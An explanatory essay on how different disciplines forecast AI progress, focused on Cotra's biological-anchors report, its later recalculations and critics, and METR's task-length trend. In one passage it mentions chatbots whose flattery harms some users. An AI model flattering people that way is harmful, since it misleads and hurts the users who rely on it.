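# What each discipline's models get systematically wrong about the future of AI

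## Five ways of forecasting AI, and how their errors can be judged

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and what will follow. Foundations use these estimates to decide what to fund, and companies and governments use them to plan. The forecasters come from disciplines as different as machine learning, economics, the study of technology and society, and international security. They work from different evidence and often forecast different things. Their forecasts for the coming decades range from a barely measurable rise in productivity to a change as large as the industrial revolution.

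Because these forecasts differ so much, combining them is a natural idea. Pooling means merging several forecasts into one number, usually the median or the mean. An ensemble is a pooled forecast built from several models that all predict the same quantity. In a Delphi exercise, experts forecast anonymously over repeated rounds, with feedback between rounds. Mixed groups have already made forecasts about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025. Whether a structured mixture of disciplines beats the best single model depends a good deal on how each discipline goes wrong, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that all the forecasts share.

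### Five questions about one technology

People who forecast with biological anchors estimate how much computation it would take to build an AI with human-level abilities. They count computation in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer), and they call the total used to build a model its training compute. Nobody knows the requirement for human-level AI, so they borrow guesses from biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain or all the calculation that animal brains did during evolution. They then estimate a date from the size of the requirement and how fast the supply of compute is growing. The method treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Grokking Bioanchors*. Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published the best-known version in 2020, posting her *Draft report on AI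 timelines* with a warning that the numbers were still in flux. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her midpoint was 2052, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. It grows when companies buy more chips or run them for longer, and when researchers find algorithms that do the same job with fewer FLOP. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A company that doubles the compute it uses to train a model, and also halves the FLOP the task requires, has four times the effective compute it had before.

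Trend extrapolators fit a curve to something that people have measured for several years and extend it, without estimating what human-level AI requires. They often use the time horizon tracked by METR, an evaluation organisation. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Because the method needs little theory, it is also a convenient baseline for judging other forecasts. Its weakness is that the forecast depends on where the trend begins, since a line through the last two years may be much steeper than a line through the last six.

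Growth economists ask how AI will affect output. They usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is a simple example of their reasoning. It uses Hulten's theorem to estimate the economy-wide productivity gain by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5% of the economy and made them 10% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Acemoglu's own inputs, taken from existing studies, give a rise of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

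Scholars of technology and society study how institutions take up a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide this process into four stages for AI. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision of one person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to firms, social norms and laws. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners saw little benefit until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, and for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station the gains hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, even if the methods improve very quickly.

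Analysts of international security ask how states and attackers will respond to AI. Unlike a cost curve, a rival government can read a forecast and act on it. Some of the longest-running evidence about forecasts of this kind comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would become nuclear powers, but not at predicting changes to national boundaries. Tetlock and his colleagues had also suspected from the start that specialists have career reasons to overrate the danger they specialise in.

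Members of each of these groups disagree with one another. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. The differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreements within them. In the literature on AI and growth alone, Karger and colleagues distinguish three schools, with Acemoglu at the sceptical end and, at the other, theorists whose models allow growth to speed itself up. A panel may therefore gain less than expected from mixing professions, because a group of economists may already disagree about as much as a group of economists and engineers would.

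It also means that nobody can score "economics" as a whole, and many individual forecasts are too vague to score either. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from their track record, because forecasters had rarely put a number on their confidence and there was seldom a baseline to show whether a question had been difficult. We can check the 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but not the 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because its makers never said what counted as reliable. The workable approach is to judge each discipline by its most explicit published forecast, one with a number, a date or at least a direction that events can contradict, without treating a verdict on Acemoglu as a verdict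 on every economist.

### Capability, use and political response

The term "AI progress" lumps together several outcomes that can change at very different speeds. Capability is what a system can do when tested. Use and economic effect cover who uses the system, for how many hours, and how this affects output and jobs. Political response is what governments, voters and rival states do about AI.

A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is weak evidence of its ability to practise law, since the exam favours memorised knowledge over skills that are hard to test. Figures for use can mislead too. By August 2024 some 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Capability also doesn't determine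 what people will do with AI. Many observers predicted that AI manipulation of elections was imminent, but Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it has not materialised, while the harm that some users suffer from flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. Political responses are also hard to predict from technical progress. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new curbs on trading. A forecaster who knew only how fast the algorithms were improving could not have predicted those curbs.

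Karger and colleagues gave survey respondents slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capability in 2030, told them that the scenarios concerned capability and not adoption, and asked for economic forecasts under each. They found that experts differed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

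By late 2026, AI's capabilities have grown far more than its measurable economic effects. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. By Todd's account, AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that month, one of seven celebrated problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, though there are hints of effects on some groups of workers. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13% in relative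 terms, but Karger and colleagues set this beside a Danish study that found similar declines and no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI. Even so, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel raised their estimates of AI's impact over nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 25% scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Both forecasters thought the event unlikely, but the one who was more confident gets a worse score. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

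Those two probabilities are close to real forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that later happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who wanted a measure that forecasters could not game. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared gaps for the event and for its opposite, so its version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the figures above. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster cannot tell which days will be wet. On the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, saying 30% every day scores an average of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 0% every day scores 0.30, which is worse than the honest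 forecast even though most days are dry. A score means little on its own because some questions are easy, so a careful judge compares it with a simple baseline on the same questions, such as a forecast of no change or a trend extrapolation.

### Blind spots and bad luck

Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen one time in ten, so a single bad score proves very little. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which players state the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. The right answer is 25%. A player who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high in every round. This is bias, an error in a predictable direction. Another player mistakes an unrelated toss for a clue and says 0% or 50% depending on how that toss fell.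 These answers average 25% but scatter around it, which is noise. Bias and noise are arguably impossible to tell apart in a single round, but the difference is clear over many rounds.

A blind spot is an error that repeats in the same direction and that a critic can trace to an assumption of the model. For example, someone who believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time will keep predicting too many heads until they correct that belief. A critic can therefore test for a blind spot by changing the suspect assumption, running the forecast again and seeing how much of the error remains.

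Repeated errors in AI forecasts can be misleading evidence of a systematic fault, because benchmark scores rise together. A year of unexpectedly fast progress will make a forecaster's estimates too low for mathematics, programming and computer use, so those errors are not independent. Tracing errors to their causes therefore matters at least as much as counting them. In the survey that Epoch AI describes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while the median for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. On that evidence, the Cybench error could be bad luck.

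Todd's own forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% for the same date, and AI hit 53% a year early. He attributes the errors to two assumptions. He had set his numbers about halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster rate since 2024, in case the acceleration faded. He had also misread the shape of the curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Todd says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is a clear example of a blind spot, though it comes from one person's account of his own record.

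### How to judge a forecast for 2050 in 2026

Forecasts about the middle of the century will not come due for decades, but parts of them come due much sooner.

One way to judge long-run forecasts is to ask the same forecasters short-run questions and see who does well. Tetlock and colleagues found some support for this: accuracy fell faster with distance on topics where specialists had no short-range edge, although their samples were small. In the 2022 tournament, however, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-run risks to humanity were. The two findings are compatible because Tetlock and colleagues asked the same question about nuclear status at 5, 10 and 25 years, whereas the tournament's short-run questions covered topics such as benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen, which are a long way from human extinction.

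Long-range forecasts also have implications for the years in between. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a constant 1% annual chance of nuclear war becomes a 63.4% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Conversely, a 50% chance of an event within 25 years implies about 2.7% a year at a constant rate. Even if that forecast were exactly right, there would be roughly a three in four chance of nothing happening in the first decade, so the absence of the event would be weak evidence against it. A model with more components gives critics more to check. For example, any year's figures for hours of use could count against a claim that diffusion takes decades.

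The quickest way to judge a forecast is to check its inputs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander uses a report card by John Crox to compare the growth rates behind the biological anchors forecast with what Epoch AI has measured since. The forecast assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. The measured figure is 10.7-fold, from about 3.6 times more training compute and 3.0 times more efficient algorithms. (The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.) Over five years, the forecast rate compounds to about 600-fold growth and the measured rate to about 140,000-fold. Readers did not have to wait until 2052, the forecast's median date, to see that it was running late. But this check doesn't test the central assumption that compute is the right thing to count, which could be wrong even if all the growth rates were right.

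## Biological anchors: the 2020 report that put the midpoint at 2052

Ajeya Cotra spent most of her effort estimating how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She spent much less on estimating when somebody would be able to afford that much compute, and this is where the forecast clearly went wrong.

### How much compute

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) starts its forecast of transformative AI (TAI) from the human brain, which she estimated performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. A typical neural network running at that speed would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

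Training a model takes far more compute than running it. Cotra estimated the training compute with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per second of experience, at human speed. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience the model needs for one useful piece of feedback. K × Pᵅ is the number of pieces it needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P. She fitted K and α to earlier models and put α at around 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.

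For example, suppose researchers want a small model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumed the model would have 3 billion parameters, run at 10¹¹ FLOP a second and have a horizon of one hour. The formula gives 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. She thought it unsurprising that nobody had trained such a model.

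The horizon was her largest uncertainty. A lot of useful work comes with quick feedback, since a model that answers customers' calls can learn from each call or even each sentence. But Cotra thought that a transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. Natural selection gave us that ability over generations that each lasted months or years, and a training process that selects for it might need episodes just as long. There were possible ways round this. For example, researchers might train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. She therefore split the brain-sized network into three hypotheses, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises her median estimate of the compute by a factor of about 3,000. (This horizon describes how a model learns.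 METR's time horizon describes which tasks a finished model can do.)

Cotra's other three hypotheses are based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She raised this lifetime figure a thousandfold, partly because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. The genome hypothesis keeps the speed of the brain-sized network and a horizon of years, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, on the reasoning that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains. For the evolution hypothesis, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation of all the animals alive at a typical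 moment, about 10²⁵ FLOP a second. She estimated the second number by assuming a population of 10²¹ animals with, on average, the nervous system of a nematode worm.

| Hypothesis | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
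| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The lifetime figure was 10²⁷ FLOP before Cotra corrected for what companies had already tried. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. Cotra thought that if that much compute, or even a few hundred times more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it or would at least be making a great deal of money. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ and discounted everything up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability.

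The weights are judgments. Cotra called the long horizon a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side, and put most of her probability on something that takes less compute. She saw no good argument for giving more than even odds to the possibility that even evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little. She gave that possibility 10%, and assumed that in those cases nobody would build transformative AI this century.

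### When somebody can afford it

Cotra forecast three growth rates to turn a quantity of compute into a date. The figures here come from the version of her inputs in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023). The compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years (1.32-fold a year). Spending on the most expensive training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until 2040 (1.41-fold a year). In the long run, it cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor (roughly 1.3-fold a year). Together, these rates increase effective compute about 2.4-fold a year.

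The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that the compute required has fallen below the compute that somebody can afford. This came to 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay. These dates are when the compute becomes affordable. Delays in other parts of the work could make transformative AI arrive later, and a cheaper route could bring it forward. Cotra guessed these roughly cancelled out, and gave 2050 as her own median. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

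### Twelve orders of magnitude

Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The most expensive models of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and twelve orders more is 10³⁵, close to Cotra's median for the medium horizon. The number of years needed to close the gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That is 32 years at 2.4-fold growth a year, and 12 years at the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI's later data imply.

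| Assumed growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's three rates | 2.4-fold | 32 | 2052 |
| Correct physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Correct algorithmic progress only | 5.5-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Correct both | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander says Cotra expected 3.6-fold annual growth, but that figure is the growth in physical compute in the newer estimate. Her own rates multiply to 2.4-fold a year, so her forecast missed by more than his comparison suggests. Over five years, her rates compound to about 80-fold growth, not the 600-fold that 3.6 would give.

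Alexander mainly blames algorithmic progress, which was the largest single error. Cotra assumed gains of about 1.3-fold a year, against an actual 3.0-fold. Judging by the table, physical compute mattered nearly as much. Cotra came close on spending and prices but left out the length of training runs, which developers have also been increasing. Even the small errors added up, because they multiply together and all ran in the same direction.

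This arithmetic simplifies her model a good deal. She used a probability distribution for the requirement, not one number, and her growth rates changed over time. She expected spending to rise steeply until 2025 and then more slowly, and algorithmic gains to level off after two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. The simple division lands exactly on 2052 partly by luck. The faster rates might not last either, since no company can multiply its spending indefinitely. The calculation is still useful for comparing the errors because it holds the requirement fixed and changes one rate at a time.

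### One study of image classifiers

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They re-ran six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the breakthrough classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement halved roughly every 16 months.

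She then assumed slower progress, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow task like classifying images but not for transformative AI, and because better training for transformative AI might require progress on several separate problems at once. These arguments were reasonable, but they moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Even without the adjustment, the gap would have taken about 24 years to close, which gives 2044.

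Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. Measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and a hard one. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, while frontier AI developers were working on much harder problems.

According to a review in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, a related explanation may be that some improvements save more compute at larger scales. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, matched the performance of the older LSTM design with 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A study of small image classifiers would miss most of such a gain.

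Replacing Cotra's 1.3 with 3.0 would not settle the matter, though, because published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their error bars are included. Most depend on a few models whose training compute outsiders have to guess. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed them gives a best guess of 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and says that the guess might change from day to day. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. I trust the direction of the correction more than its size. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, even a 2-fold annual gain, the bottom of that interval, closes the gap in 14 years.

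The dependence on scale also raises a problem for Cotra's model, which multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent. If better algorithms help mainly when developers use more compute, a slowdown in one would slow the other too, and the forecast would be too confident.

### Davidson's extension and the 2025 recalculation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept Cotra's distribution for the compute required, but in his model AI gradually automates research on algorithms and chips, as well as other work, which speeds up progress. He also allowed for more spending on the largest training run, and for the possibility that developers could automate work sooner by running huge numbers of AI copies. Together, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

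He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would require about 10,000 times more effective compute, and calculated that it would take around eight years without any help from AI. With AI speeding up the research, and with uncertainty about the inputs included, his median estimate was about three years.

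In 2025 John Crox reran this model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander reports that Epoch AI's numbers bring the estimate to 2030, but Crox changed two things. He raised the growth rates from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, which moved full automation from 2040 in the standard version of the model to late 2034. He also judged that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Together the changes gave late 2028, and his average across several scenarios was about 2030. Better growth rates account for only about half of the shift. The rest came from a new estimate of the compute requirement, which the anchors were supposed to supply. Crox based his estimate on what AI systems could do instead of on biology.

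### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He thought the anchors were no guide to how much compute AI needs. He also expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find some.

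Events have favoured Yudkowsky on the date, but his reasons have done less well. Alexander argues that no new paradigm has arrived, that the relationship between compute and performance has mostly held, and that timelines shortened because existing methods produced results sooner. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, arguing that Yudkowsky had in mind just the kind of change seen since 2024. Developers have since made large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer, and GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last.

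I think Cotra partly anticipated the new technique. She had listed chaining short reasoning steps as a way to shorten the horizon, so the technique fits her framework. But she expected such methods to be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She also wrote that a more accurate model would make shorter horizons more likely over time, whereas hers kept the weights fixed.

Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon network barely changes the result. The LessWrong post replies that if a method produces one estimate that counts mostly nematodes, we should doubt its other estimates too, even if the average looks sensible. That is a fair reason to have less confidence in the report. However, if the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by only about eight years at Cotra's growth rate and three at the measured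 one. Until transformative AI exists, nobody can check whether every anchor is wrong by far more than that.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argues in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report shows transformative AI is fairly likely this century even if researchers have to get there by brute force. Nothing since 2020 has counted against that. But the report also gave a median and a 10% date, and readers used them. The report's weakness was at the early end, where Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical estimate.

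Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained instead that the elaborate model added little to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. This is not quite right, because with prices halving every 2.5 years and nothing else changing, the twelve orders of magnitude would take a century. But his more general point, that the answer depended on one or two inputs that Cotra had hardly studied, such as algorithmic progress, has held up very well.

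### Did social pressure set the date?

In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, one reader suggested a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the reader speculated, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The reader was accusing her of ordinary motivated reasoning, not dishonesty. As evidence, the reader cited her August 2022 move to a median of 2040, which went in the same direction as general opinion and which she attributed largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

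Alexander replied that looking into the matter had made him believe this less. Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from, so she had little choice. Even if she had adjusted its figure up instead of down, her date would still have been far too late.

The second part of this is plausible, because the unadjusted figure leads to 2044. The first is a little too strong. Cotra knew of another study, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), and relied on a colleague's summary of it. The critic also had a good answer, which was that Cotra's 2022 update changed about five things, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so there were other ways to reach an earlier date. Neither side can prove its case. Still, Cotra and her employer were not alone in leaning towards late dates. When Hadshar put superforecasters' forecasts from the 2022 tournament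 into Cotra's model, the median moved later, to about 2090.

### The blind spot

The superforecasters expected the compute needed for a fixed task to halve every 1.6 years, which was faster than Cotra's rate and closer to the truth. But they also expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They put the most expensive run by the end of 2024 at $35 million, which developers had already passed by 2023. Their error on spending was so large that their better estimate of the compute trend did not help.

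Cotra studied compute requirements much more carefully than the hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending that decided the date. She examined the computation of nematodes and the information content of the genome, but wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". On hardware prices, she had neither read the semiconductor industry's forecasts nor interviewed its experts. An early response, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, points out that she had spent most of her time on the distribution of compute requirements and relatively little on the other three quantities, and disagrees with her numbers for those three.

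The imbalance is understandable. Nobody knew the compute requirement, and her distribution for it spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, so it seemed to need the most work. But an error in the requirement enters the calculation once, while an error in a growth rate compounds every year. Underestimating algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.3 a year produces an error of about 65-fold after five years.

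Her treatment of uncertainty followed the same pattern. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions that change over time. If Cotra had let algorithmic progress range from 1.2-fold to 3-fold a year and kept her other inputs the same, the gap would have closed in 34 years at the slowest rate and 16 at the fastest. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected many readers to change it, but her probabilities did not reflect this doubt.

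Distributions alone would not have been enough. Three years later, Davidson ran a more sophisticated model thousands of times with varied inputs, but his central growth rates were still too low and his median was also too late. That repetition is the best reason to call the error a blind spot rather than bad luck.

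## Trend extrapolation: task-length curves and the AI 2027 scenario

Trend extrapolators start from what AI systems can already do, whereas Cotra had to base her compute requirement on biology. Since 2025 many extrapolators have relied on METR's chart of time horizons. The AI 2027 scenario, probably the best-known forecast of this kind, combined that chart with growth in compute to date the events in its story about the next few years.

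### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

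They then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For the 21 tasks without human times, they used researchers' estimates.

Each AI model attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's results:

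probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted for each model. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. When a task's length equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 0.86 (using natural logarithms), a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is close to the measured results, where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

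A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and an agent's chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

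### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, which is between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years. The line through all the models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

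They noted that o3 was above the line and that progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had only seven leading models from that period. Over 24 months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | One-month tasks, counting from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | Early 2029 |
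| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | Mid-2027 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 102-fold | Spring 2027 |

The last column gives the date when an AI would complete half of the tasks that take a person a month of work, or 167 hours. That task length is about 6.5 doublings beyond o3's, so each extra month in the doubling time delays the date by six or seven months. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, with 80% of the probability in a window of about two years. They warned that this window left out future changes in the trend, one of their two main sources of uncertainty.

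The trend did change, or at least the faster rate proved right. Starting from o3's horizon, a seven-month doubling time implies a horizon of about 6 hours in April 2026, and a four-month doubling time implies about 15 hours. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview that month, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts an early version's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR could not be more exact because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

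In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### How solid the measurements are

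The doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too long or too short, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A constant error shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

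Measured human times are also scarcest for long tasks, which now matter most. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

Difficulty for an AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, where METR had assumed a constant relationship. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a two-minute task is about as hard for an AI as a half-hour one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian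 do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as the existing ones. Another flat stretch among week-long tasks could make the horizon jump without much change in ability.

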